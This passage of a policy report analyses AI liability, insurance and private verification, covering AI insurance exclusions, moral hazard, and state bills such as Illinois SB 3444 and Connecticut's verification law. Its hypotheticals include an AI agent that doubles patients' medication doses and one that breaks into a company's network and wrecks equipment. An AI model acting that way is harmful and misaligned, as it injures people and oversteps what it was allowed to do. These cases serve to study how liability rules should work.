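Congress debated the problem for about 25 years before it passed the Good Samaritan Remediation of Abandoned Hardrock Mines Act in December 2024. The Environmental Protection Agency can now give permits to volunteers who played no part in causing the pollution and aren't already liable for it. A volunteer has to submit a plan, show that it can pay for the work and stick to low-risk projects. In return, it isn't liable for the old pollution. If it breaks the terms of its permit and makes the site worse, it has to restore the site to its earlier condition.

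Congress had reason to be careful, because in 2015 a crew working for the Environmental Protection Agency itself accidentally released about three million gallons of polluted water from the Gold King Mine in Colorado and turned a river orange.

The law is a pilot scheme that allows at most 15 permits over seven years. Even if the agency issued all 15 and each covered one of the 22,500 known hazards, they would reach fewer than one in a thousand. In December 2026, nearly two years in, it is too early to judge the scheme by its effect on rivers, which can take years to recover. Legal protection also doesn't pay for the work, so if volunteers leave permits unused, a shortage of money may have been a bigger obstacle than liability.

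### What an AI version would copy

The SAFETY Act may already cover a few AI safeguards. It protects software designed to prevent terrorism, so a filter that stops a chatbot from helping someone build a weapon could arguably qualify. A tool meant to stop an AI agent from causing an accident probably couldn't, because nobody would have intended the harm.

A broader law could borrow the Act's limited scope. The Act covers only claims arising from terrorism, so the seller of a scanner that injures a passenger on an ordinary day gets no protection. Lawmakers could protect the supplier of a monitoring tool from claims over another company's AI system, but leave the supplier liable for harm the tool causes by itself. The system's developer would stay fully liable, as implant makers did after 1998. Required insurance would guarantee victims some compensation, although lawmakers would need a better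 way to set the amount of coverage than by the premium a seller can comfortably afford.

Government vetting would be harder to copy for AI. DHS can take up to 120 days to review an application, and a company that updated its model every month would have released about four versions by then. Designations last five to eight years, and equipment sold during that time keeps its protection permanently.

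The department faced a milder form of this problem in 2003. Its interim rule ended a designation automatically if the seller significantly changed the product, unless DHS approved the change. Albright gave the example of a company switching a device from plastic to steel. Stan Soloway, who represented companies that sell services to the government, objected that services evolve all the time and nobody can fully define them in advance.

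A description of a change to an AI model may not show whether the change matters. A little extra training can alter how the model behaves in situations its developer didn't consider, so a reviewer would have to repeat the tests. An unchanged monitoring tool can also become useless if the model it monitors starts to misbehave in a new way. If every change put the legal protection at risk, a supplier would have a reason to leave a known flaw unfixed.

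DHS does approve some things that change, such as the security programme at Petco Park, which staff must adapt to each event. A reviewer could likewise approve the way a company tests and updates its models instead of one version, and private verification bodies might be able to check more often than a government department. Shorter approvals would also help. The SAFETY Act has a separate designation that protects technologies that still need testing, but only for a limited trial period, which would suit a new AI safeguard better than a five-year award.

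## Can AI companies buy insurance, and does it make them safer?

The SAFETY Act ties a seller's liability limit to the insurance the seller can reasonably afford, so an AI law modeled on it would depend on what insurers are willing to sell. As of late 2026, insurers sell AI companies some cover, but far less than the largest developers might owe. They are also preparing to exclude AI losses from the ordinary policies that other businesses hold.

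### Exclusions that insurers can now use

Most American companies hold a general liability policy, which pays when the company injures someone, damages property or harms someone's reputation. Many insurers take their policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional exclusions for generative AI that ISO has offered insurers since January 2026. The broadest excludes all of these harms if they arise from generative AI. Another excludes only "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The last excludes injuries and damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

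W.R. Berkley went further. Its exclusion, for policies that protect directors and professional firms, applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a customer could lose its cover because a plaintiff mentioned AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. (Fathom, which promotes private bodies to verify AI systems, paid for the CSIS paper.)

CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed for AI exclusions with state regulators, but it is much harder to tell how many use them. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, written for insurance agents, explains that insurers often file a form just to have it in reserve. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet, according to Futurism's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI*. In July 2026, Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions, didn't know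 how many insurers had adopted them.

The reported approval rates also differ. The press report that CSIS cites put approvals above 80 per cent. Big “I” describes an analysis of filings up to April 2026, which found that regulators had approved about 41 per cent and refused less than 1 per cent. That analysis probably included many pending filings. Either way, regulators don't seem to be resisting much.

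A policy that neither mentions nor excludes AI may still cover AI losses, which insurers call silent cover. Trout and colleagues think most of insurers' exposure to AI agents takes this form. A company with silent cover can't be sure it is insured until a claim arrives. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers didn't have to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. Some cyber policies cover the actions of a "user", and a court might decide that the word means only employees and contractors, which would exclude AI agents.

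### Limits of $50 million against claims in the billions

A few specialist firms do sell insurance that explicitly covers AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Armilla, a start-up backed by two Lloyd's of London syndicates, offers up to $25 million in coverage. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs Trout, offers up to $50 million.

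Since 2018, the insurer Munich Re has sold a different kind of policy, which pays if a model's error rate is higher than a target agreed with the customer. A company can claim for its own losses without anyone suing first.

These policies suit companies that control the model they use, because the insurer can inspect it. AXA XL's policy extension of October 2024 covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT, as most small businesses do.

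Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the insurance industry didn't yet have enough capacity for the companies that provide the most capable models. OpenAI reportedly bought cover of up to $300 million for AI risks through Aon. Claims against it run into the billions, although plaintiffs often ask for much more than they get. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case, five times OpenAI's reported cover.

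Some AI companies have therefore considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly explored captives, which are insurers that businesses own to insure themselves. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some risks.

A captive doesn't reduce a loss for the group that owns it. If a developer puts $500 million into a captive and then loses a $500 million case, the group is $500 million poorer, as it would have been without the captive. But the money is there when victims need it. The captive can also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, to pass part of the risk to somebody else.

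The owner of a captive still bears the loss, so it keeps its reasons to be careful. But a captive doesn't give an outsider a financial reason to inspect the developer's work. Trout would not let developers meet a legal insurance requirement with a pure captive, which insures only its owner.

### What a customer can recover from its AI supplier

AI developers also limit their losses by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that Anthropic and other suppliers offer comparable terms.

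Suppose the pharmacy chain whose AI agent doubled patients' doses had paid the agent's developer $2 million that year. If the patients won $100 million from the chain, the chain could recover at most $2 million from the developer. The contract doesn't stop the patients from suing the developer themselves, because they didn't sign it. But they might find it easier to sue the pharmacy, which gave them the pills.

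Copyright is an exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all promise to indemnify business customers against certain claims that the companies' models infringe intellectual property. They don't offer a similar indemnity for injuries, defamation, discrimination or fraud.

It makes sense for developers to bear the copyright risk, because they chose the training data and customers can't check it. The same argument could apply to many dangerous errors, since customers can't inspect the model's internals either. But how a customer uses the model also affects the risk of injury, and a single injury claim could be much larger than the fees the customer pays.

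A customer could look for a supplier with better terms, but has only a handful to choose from. CSIS reports that large companies accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers. These contracts cap developers' liability without any new law. They weaken a developer's legal reason to prevent its customers' losses, although it could still lose business after a serious failure.

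### Why AI is hard to insure

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, applied them to generative AI and found that the three worst problems were the size of the largest possible loss, the size of the average loss, and how much less the insurer knows about the risk than the customer does.

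| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Difficulty with generative AI | Fails outright? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance | Without systematic testing, it is hard to tell random errors from built-in ones | No |
| Largest possible loss | A worst case the insurer can afford | One failure can disrupt many companies | Yes |
| Average loss | A moderate cost per claim | Fines and widespread misinformation can be very expensive | Yes |
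| Frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | There is little history, and companies use AI in very different ways | No |
| Information | Nearly as much knowledge as the customer has | The insurer can't easily check the system or its safeguards | Yes |
| Premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms | No |
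| Limits | Enough cover to be useful to customers | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | No |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | AI can produce harmful or biased content | No |
| Legality | Cover that complies with clear laws | Rules on copyright, liability and AI are still changing | No |

Five of the six criteria that AI doesn't fail outright raise some difficulty, and the sixth raises very little. The Geneva Association calls the ratings subjective. It also finds that older, narrower AI is much easier to insure, because a system that does one defined task fails more predictably.

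Insurers normally set prices by looking at past claims. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, so last year's claims may be a poor guide to this year's agents. Trout and colleagues suggest setting prices from the results of safety tests instead, much as a cyber insurer might hire someone to try to break into a customer's network.

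Testing doesn't help insurers if they can't access the model. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models because they are so good at finding software flaws. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers can't judge the most capable models because of restrictions like this and because public tests have become too easy.

Insurers collect little information about how their customers use AI. As a result, most answers in a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market were based on opinion rather than data.

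An insurer that can't tell careful customers from careless ones can drive the careful ones away. Suppose half of its customers test their AI agents and expect $10,000 a year in losses, while the other half don't test and expect $50,000. The insurer has to charge everyone at least $30,000 to cover its claims. The careful firms may leave rather than pay three times their expected losses, and the insurer would then have to charge the rest $50,000. The Geneva Association's survey of 600 businesses found that firms that had already suffered severe AI failures were more interested in buying cover, which would worry an insurer that can't identify the riskier firms.

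The third difficulty is that one faulty model can cause thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and will almost never receive more than 130, so it can charge each customer a little over $10,000 and keep a modest reserve.

Now suppose every customer uses the same model, and a fault that affects all of them occurs once in 100 years on average. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the fault occurs. At $110 million a year, it would take about 90 years to collect $10 billion in premiums.

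The real market falls between these cases. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80 per cent of deployments depend on three model providers, but a fault at one provider wouldn't necessarily harm all its customers. Kalinich said the industry could handle a single loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims from one provider's mistake, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

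For now, even Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at the model provider. A business could therefore insure its AI agent and still not be covered for the failure it has the least control over.

### Is the worry exaggerated?

Some insurance scholars think the market will solve most of this by itself. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026), Abraham and Sharkey predicted that fears about insurability would turn out to be exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that some existing policies already cover AI losses without mentioning AI ("silent cover"), and that specialist insurers have begun to sell policies that name it. Cyber insurance began in the same way and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

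Abraham and Sharkey also argue for treating different AI losses separately, which helps answer CSIS's argument that an insurer can't know what a typical claim will cost. CSIS says the same kind of AI failure has produced losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars to $1.5 billion. But the smallest loss came from an airline chatbot's mistake about a refund, and the largest was Anthropic's copyright settlement over books it had used for training. The list also includes a $25 million fraud in which criminals impersonated a company's executives, and a $110 million lawsuit that Google hadn't lost. An insurer would price these risks separately, and each might have a much narrower range of losses.

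CSIS also cites a chart showing no cover for about 80 per cent of the combinations of AI risk and insurance policy. The Geneva Association adapted the chart from one that Aon published in 2023, before ISO's exclusions existed, so it can't show that insurers have since cut back cover. Many of the gaps are also ordinary, since a policy against employment claims, for instance, isn't expected to pay for a product recall.

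Cyber insurance is a less reassuring comparison on timing, because that market took about 20 years to mature. A break-in at one company also doesn't usually spread to every company that uses the same software, although one faulty update disrupted thousands of companies in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer a large company billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if they cooperate on data and standards. Several of the contributors work for insurers and brokers that would sell this cover.

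It is also unclear how much the lack of insurance holds anyone back. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept releasing models with far less cover than they might need, so CSIS's claim that uninsured activities are in effect forbidden isn't true of them. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 per cent of business leaders had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors. That finding is about how much businesses use AI, and slowing down because a system might malfunction can be a sensible precaution.

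The argument is stronger for a small supplier of safety tools. Companies often refuse to sign contracts with suppliers that can't show they have insurance, so a start-up that couldn't buy any might never sell its monitoring tool. But a policy with a limit of $25 million or $50 million would probably satisfy many customers.

Insurance also can't help a supplier whose expected claims are too high. The start-up with the $4 million monitoring tool would still lose money, because an insurer would have to charge at least the $3 million in expected claims, and the tool's profit is only $2 million. Insurance would help only if the start-up could afford the average cost of claims but feared a rare, ruinous judgment.

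### Monitoring against moral hazard

An insured company has less to lose from an accident, so it may take less care. Trout argues that insurance makes companies safer only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this moral hazard.

Insurers can try to make AI companies safer by charging careful customers less, making customers bear the first part of a loss, inspecting them, or refusing to insure or pay those that break agreed safety rules. They can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter laws. Critics reply that insurers often underprice risks to win customers, and sometimes help them avoid liability by complying only on paper or hiding information.

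Suppose a company runs an AI agent that has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $50 million of harm. Testing the agent would cost $300,000 a year and halve that chance. The company is liable for all the harm and can afford to pay for it.

| Insurance | Company's cost without tests | Company's cost with tests | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1m | $0.3m + $0.5m = $0.8m | Yes |
| Full cover at the same premium for everyone | $1m | $0.3m + $1m = $1.3m | No |
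| Full cover at half price for companies that test | $1m | $0.3m + $0.5m = $0.8m | Yes |
| The same, but checking the tests adds $250,000 to the premium | $1m | $0.3m + $0.75m = $1.05m | No |

If the insurer charges every company the same premium, the company stops testing and the expected harm doubles. A $10 million deductible wouldn't be enough to make the company test, because testing would then save it only $100,000. If the insurer offers a discount for testing, the company tests again, provided that the insurer can check the tests cheaply.

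But the discount only restores the incentive to test that the company had without insurance. Insurance can do better than liability alone only if liability leaves the company with too little reason to test, for example because the company is judgment-proof or overconfident. Suppose the company thinks an accident is five times less likely than it really is. It expects the tests to save only $100,000, so without insurance it doesn't run them. An insurer that knows the true risk could persuade it to run them with a $500,000 discount.

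An overconfident company would think the premium far too high and wouldn't buy the policy. Trout therefore expects the main benefits only if the law requires developers to hold insurance.

How much insurers improve safety also depends on the customer, the risk, the type of insurer and how much competition it faces. Trout expects little improvement from insuring small risks or accidents that harm a product's own buyers, because buyers already put pressure on the seller. He sees much more potential in insuring against catastrophes that harm outsiders. He has in mind a single specialist insurer that covers a few large developers, ideally one the developers own jointly, as American nuclear operators own theirs.

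The present market is almost nothing like this. Several firms compete to sell policies with low limits that mainly cover ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot giving wrong information. Trout's employer sells this kind of insurance, but his reasoning implies that it has relatively little potential to make AI safer.

Insurers' influence also depends on liability law, and a cap on liability could undermine their role as private regulators. If a law capped a developer's liability at $30 million, the developer would have no reason to buy $300 million of liability insurance, and insurers would have less reason to inspect the developer.

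Trout finds that insurers would do most for safety if the law made one party strictly liable, meaning liable whether or not it was careless. But Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability for businesses would duplicate a lot of insurance. Many potential victims already have health insurance, for example, and they would also pay for the businesses' liability cover through higher prices. They could end up worse off if the gain in safety was smaller than the extra cost.

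### Electrical fires, anaesthesia and cyberattacks

The best-known success came with electric power. In 1894 American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in response to the new danger of electrical fires. It tested electrical products and listed the ones that passed. Two years later fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association, which writes model safety codes. Most state and local governments have since made such codes law, and insurers reinforce the codes by grading how strictly each community enforces them.

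Car insurers did something similar in 1959, when they founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Its crash tests have influenced car design for decades.

In these cases insurers shared the cost of safety research that no single insurer had much reason to fund alone, since its rivals would have benefited too. Governments also helped by making the fire codes compulsory. The history shows that insurers can create useful standards, but not how many fires those standards prevented.

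In anaesthesia, lawsuits themselves improved safety. In the 1980s American anaesthetists began collecting insurers' files on finished malpractice claims for the Closed Claims Project. Many of the worst injuries involved breathing problems that better monitoring could have caught in time. Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to reduce deaths sharply and making insurance easier to get. Better monitors became widely available at about the same time, so the project was not the only cause of the improvement.

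The project worked partly because the claims were closed, so sharing the files couldn't help plaintiffs win those cases. Cyber insurers, by contrast, often don't get to see the findings of investigations they pay for.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, draw a much more pessimistic lesson from cybersecurity. According to CSIS's account of their study, cyber insurers competed by offering lower prices and wider cover rather than by making their customers more secure. They set shallow safety requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed customers who paid ransoms to hackers, which may have helped finance more attacks.

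AI insurers are copying the cyber insurance market, which grew large without doing much to reduce the risks it covered. AI insurance could likewise grow, as Abraham and Sharkey predict, without making AI companies any safer.

CSIS first argues that insurers' requirements determined how companies handled cybersecurity in practice, and calls insurance the only regulator that kept up with the technology, but later accepts Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence and calls cyber insurance a cautionary example. The second view fits the evidence better, although after ransomware losses rose around 2020, insurers did start to demand basic protections such as two-step logins.

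In CSIS's view, the cyber insurance market failed as a regulator because insurers never shared their data or agreed on standards that an auditor could check. In other fields, Underwriters Laboratories supplied such standards and the Closed Claims Project supplied shared data. Schwarcz and Wolff also want better data, but they would have regulators require companies to report AI incidents in a standard form rather than wait for insurers to collect it.

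### Cover that depends on an audit

AIUC is trying to avoid the mistakes of cyber insurance. To buy its cover, a company must have its AI agent certified under AIUC-1, a safety and reliability standard. Outside evaluators test the agent every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

Most insurers rely on weaker checks. Beazley's underwriters, for example, ask customers how they manage AI, but a company can answer such questions well without running a single test. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked about different things, but they suggest that some insurers are too trusting.

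Quarterly tests should catch more than a questionnaire, though a company that updates its agent every week could make a dozen changes between tests. AIUC has a reason to make the tests strict, because it can lose business if its policies produce too many claims. But a strict standard puts off customers, and cyber insurers relaxed their requirements to win business.

There is no good public evidence yet that AIUC-1 reduces accidents. CSIS describes the scheme as a working example of companies choosing to pay for verification, but gives no figures on losses. One policyholder's decision to get certified shows that it wanted the insurance, or perhaps the good publicity.

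It could take years to find out whether certification reduces losses. If 2 per cent of uncertified companies have a serious AI loss each year and certification halves that rate, an insurer would need to follow about 2,300 certified and 2,300 uncertified companies for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Even then, careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, so they might have had fewer accidents anyway. A fairer test would compare similar companies certified at different times and check whether each company's losses fell after it was certified.

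## What should AI firms have to do in return for legal protection?

AIUC sells insurance only to companies that pass an audit. Several American lawmakers have proposed bills that would similarly protect companies from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. The bills differ in how much liability they remove, and even more in what a company has to do to qualify. Some require a measure that should make accidents less likely, such as fixing the problems an outside tester finds, while others require little more than a document.

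The table compares four of them. The last two use independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies approved by a state to check AI systems against risk standards. California's SB 813 was an earlier attempt at the same idea.

| Proposal | What the company gets | What it must do | What defeats the protection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | No liability for certain catastrophes | Publish a safety protocol, follow it before release and publish a report on the model | Intent or recklessness | Stalled in the state senate in May 2026 |
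| Federal RISE Act | No liability for errors when professionals use its product | Publish technical documents and update them | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, or harm caused by a late update | Introduced in 2025 but not law |
| Ohio HB 628 | A presumption that it isn't liable | Pass verification by an IVO | Evidence strong enough to overcome the presumption | Still in a House committee in July 2026 |
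| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | The right to show its verification to a court | Pass verification by an IVO | Recklessness, misleading the IVO or ignoring a fix that the IVO required | Law since June 2026; takes effect in October 2027 |

### No liability for catastrophes

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would protect some AI developers from liability for "critical harms". It covers developers of models that take more than 10^26 calculations, or more than $100 million of computing, to train. A critical harm must kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or cause at least $1 billion of property damage. It must also result from the model helping someone create or use a weapon of mass destruction, or from the model doing something by itself that would be a crime if a person did it.

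The bill doesn't cover smaller disasters, so a developer could owe more for causing less damage. Suppose a developer is careless but not reckless, and its AI agent breaks into a company's network and wrecks the equipment. The developer could owe the full amount if the damage came to $900 million, but would owe nothing if it came to $1 billion.

To qualify, a developer would have to publish a protocol summarising how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it before releasing the model. But the developer writes the protocol, and the bill sets no minimum standard for the tests, so a company that promised two cheap tests and ran them could qualify. The bill also doesn't require the developer to keep following the protocol after release, when users may discover dangers that the tests missed.

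A developer with a similar protocol could instead agree to follow the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose AI, or sign an agreement that lets a federal agency test its models. Either could do more for safety than a protocol the developer wrote for itself. However, the developer wouldn't have to show that it had obeyed the European rules or fix any problems the federal testers found.

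Two law professors criticised the bill in Munis (2026), *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. Anat Lior said that for highly dangerous activities, liability usually doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Gabriel Weil, who has worked with lawmakers on bills to increase developers' liability, objected that companies would get "near total protection" from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement.

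Weil's objection is strong because customers put little pressure on developers to prevent catastrophes. But many developers couldn't pay for a very large catastrophe even without the bill. If a company with $3 billion in assets caused a $50 billion disaster, the bill would save it $3 billion, because it couldn't have paid the other $47 billion.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in Illinois

Senator Bill Cunningham presented SB 3444 at a hearing in April 2026. Cutinello (2026) reports in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* that the bill was an OpenAI initiative. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for it and warned against a patchwork of inconsistent state rules. Tolomia (2026) reports in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said approaches like this reduced the risk of serious harm while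 still letting people and businesses use the technology.

Neither statement claimed that the threat of lawsuits was stopping OpenAI from spending on safety. The argument about a patchwork supports a single set of rules, which could be strict or lenient. TechNet, a trade association, added that companies might stop operating in Illinois if its rules were too unusual. That warning is about where companies operate, and it would apply equally to an unusual state law that increased liability.

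Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, since developers would have remained liable for smaller harms and for reckless conduct. The bill would have given Anthropic the same protection as OpenAI, so Anthropic was arguing against its own immediate financial interest, though it may have hoped to look more responsible than its rival.

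The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued at the hearing for more regulation. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, pointed out that at least three leading developers had said in their own safety evaluations that their models might help novices build biological weapons. SB 3444 would have removed liability for this danger, among others. The group supported a different Illinois bill, SB 315, which requires outside audits.

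In May OpenAI changed its position. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that Niedermeyer told the state senate in writing that the company did not support the bill's liability protection. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and had been "silent" about the protection.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the text of SB 3444. The bill requires developers to publish a protocol only if they want the protection, so a developer that didn't want it could ignore the bill. Without the protection, the bill would contain little more than a ban on false statements about agreements with federal agencies.

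OpenAI and Anthropic then both endorsed SB 315. SB 3444 missed a committee deadline. The senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026).

### Immunity in return for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in 2025. It would protect AI developers when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. If a lawyer relied on a legal argument that an AI system had made up, the client could still sue the lawyer but not the developer.

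The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) justifies legal protection mainly by finding that unclear liability makes it harder to bring AI into professional work. This argument concerns how much professionals use AI, although the bill also aims to help them judge when to use it.

In return for immunity, a developer would have to publish two documents and keep them available. The first, a model card, describes the product's training data, test results, limits and safeguards. The second, a model specification, contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including those that users don't normally see. The developer could remove trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety, and would have to explain each removal. SB 3444, by contrast, lets developers make "appropriate" redactions without explaining them. The developer would also have to tell professionals about the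 product's known limitations and ways of failing.

These documents could prevent some accidents because readers can act on them. If a developer warns that its tool often misses fractures in children's X-rays, a doctor can check those X-rays without the tool. Doctors would also remain liable for their own mistakes, which would give them a reason to prefer safer tools. Galasso and Luo found that caps on doctors' liability reduced medical invention, which suggests that doctors' demand for safer tools encourages invention.

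But the developer would have little legal reason to fix the tool. Once it discovered a serious new problem, it would have 30 days to update its documents. It would lose its immunity only if it missed that deadline and the missing update then caused harm. Suppose it discovered the fracture problem on 1 March and published a warning on 30 March. It would keep its immunity for an injury to a child on 20 March, and for another injury a year later, unless a court found it reckless to keep selling the tool without fixing it.

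The RISE Act's immunity wouldn't cover a system that works without a professional's judgement. In the pharmacy chain example, the developer might be immune if a pharmacist had reviewed the agent's orders, but probably not if the agent had sent them out by itself. As AI agents do more work alone, the immunity would cover a smaller share of their work.

The bill would have taken effect on 1 December 2025, but Congress had not enacted it by then. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

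### The case for private verifiers

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, helped develop the idea of exchanging legal protection for private certification, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight*. Ball has also said that the industry could most easily unite behind a federal standard that protects developers from most liability if they meet certain conditions, according to the California State Senate's *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California’s AI rules*.

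The main argument for private verifiers is that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed AI rules and can't update them quickly enough. Fathom wants governments to set safety goals and let competing groups of experts work out how to test for them. Courts also lack expertise, and they usually act only after somebody has been hurt. A verifier could find a flaw before release and require the developer to fix it.

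Legal protection is supposed to persuade companies to take part. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told Axios that certification bodies for AI safety would emerge whatever lawmakers did, but would work much better with public targets and accountability. If so, lawmakers don't need to offer protection to create a market for verification. AIUC already sells certification together with insurance.

California's SB 813 stalled in 2025. Freedman planned a revised version for 2026 that would change the type of protection companies received. In May 2026, Fathom counted Connecticut as the second state to pass legislation on independent verification, after Virginia, which had ordered a study.

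Representative Ty Mathews introduced Ohio's HB 628 in December 2025. The bill would let the state's attorney general license IVOs. If an IVO verified an AI system, courts would presume that its developer and the businesses using it were not liable for harm it caused. A committee heard from Mathews and Fathom in March 2026, but the bill had not reached a full House vote by July. The legislative session ends in December.

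The presumption's value depends on how much evidence it takes to overcome it. An injured person normally has to prove carelessness or a defect anyway, so a weak presumption would barely change the case, but one that required unusually strong proof could come close to immunity. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission, which advises the state's lawmakers, expects the bill to affect very few lawsuits at first. Since the presumption also covers businesses that use AI, it could lead them to prefer verified products, much as the SAFETY Act gives airports a reason to prefer approved scanners.

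### What Connecticut offers

Only Connecticut, among these states, has enacted the exchange. The governor signed the law on 2 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026). Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers. It takes effect in October 2027 and ends in March 2031.

Verification gives a company much less than immunity. A company sued for injury or property damage can tell the court that its model passed verification, and the jury can give that fact as much weight as it likes. The company can't use its verification against the state's attorney general or other state agencies, and can use it only for the risks that the verifier checked. For example, a certificate for children's safety wouldn't help in a lawsuit over a computer break-in.

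A company loses even this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier in an important way or failed to make a correction the verifier required. The last condition is the best feature of any of the four proposals because it makes protection depend on fixing problems. Under the RISE Act, a developer could describe the same problem without fixing it and still be protected.

Verifiers must also have a procedure for rechecking a model after an important change to its training data, purpose or setting, and for suspending its verification if necessary. This partly solves the problem of models that change after approval, though the developer may be the only one that knows about a change.

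The reward may be too small to attract many companies. Suppose a company expects to pay $1 million a year in injury claims, and verification costs $200,000 a year. Verification would pay for itself only if the right to show jurors a certificate cut those payments by at least a fifth. Courts often already let defendants show that they followed industry standards, so the law may add little. Some companies might still want verification because it impresses customers.

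### Would companies choose the most lenient verifier?

If every verifier offers the same legal benefit, a company has a reason to choose the one that asks for the least. Suppose a strict verifier charges $500,000 and usually requires another $2 million of safety work, while a lenient one charges $200,000 and requires nothing. Both certificates count equally in court. A company that cared only about cost would choose the lenient verifier and save $2.3 million, and the strict one would have to relax its standards or lose customers.

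Fathom compares its approach to financial auditing, which has had this problem. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. The auditor Arthur Andersen earned large fees from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

Connecticut addresses this by controlling who can be a verifier. Applicants must explain how they will stay independent and avoid conflicts of interest. The state's consumer protection commissioner can remove a verifier that isn't independent or whose checks are ineffective or misleading. The commissioner can also act if a verified model causes the kind of harm that the verifier was supposed to prevent, and the harm reveals a serious weakness in the verifier's methods. Ohio's bill would similarly let the attorney general revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence or failed to reduce risks effectively, according to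 the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

These rules should stop the worst abuses, such as a developer setting up its own verifier, but they are less likely to stop a gradual decline in standards. Fathom describes a system where the state sets the safety goals, but under Connecticut's law each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and its own targets. The state then has to decide whether they are strict enough. Supporters want private verifiers partly because governments lack the expertise to make such judgements.

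The state could instead judge verifiers by results, which takes less expertise. Verifiers must share data with the state and report every year. If one verifier's customers had three times as many accidents as similar companies, officials could see that something was wrong. But this works only for common accidents. If each verified developer had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, a verifier with five customers would go about 20 years on average before one of them did. Until then, a lenient verifier could look as good as a strict one.

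The pilot is also too short to show much about safety. State officials and a research institute at the University of Connecticut must evaluate it by the end of 2028, about 15 months after it can begin. They could count the companies that joined and check how strict the verifiers were, but there probably wouldn't be enough accidents to tell whether verified models caused less harm.

Connecticut's law also doesn't say what happens to verified companies if their verifier loses its approval. If those companies lost their legal benefit too, they would have a reason to avoid verifiers with a bad reputation. Lawmakers could also have the state assign verifiers to companies, so that a verifier couldn't win business by being lenient. Either change would matter more if the legal benefit were larger. Under Connecticut's law, a bad certificate can't harm victims much, because a jury can ignore it.

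### Proposals to increase liability

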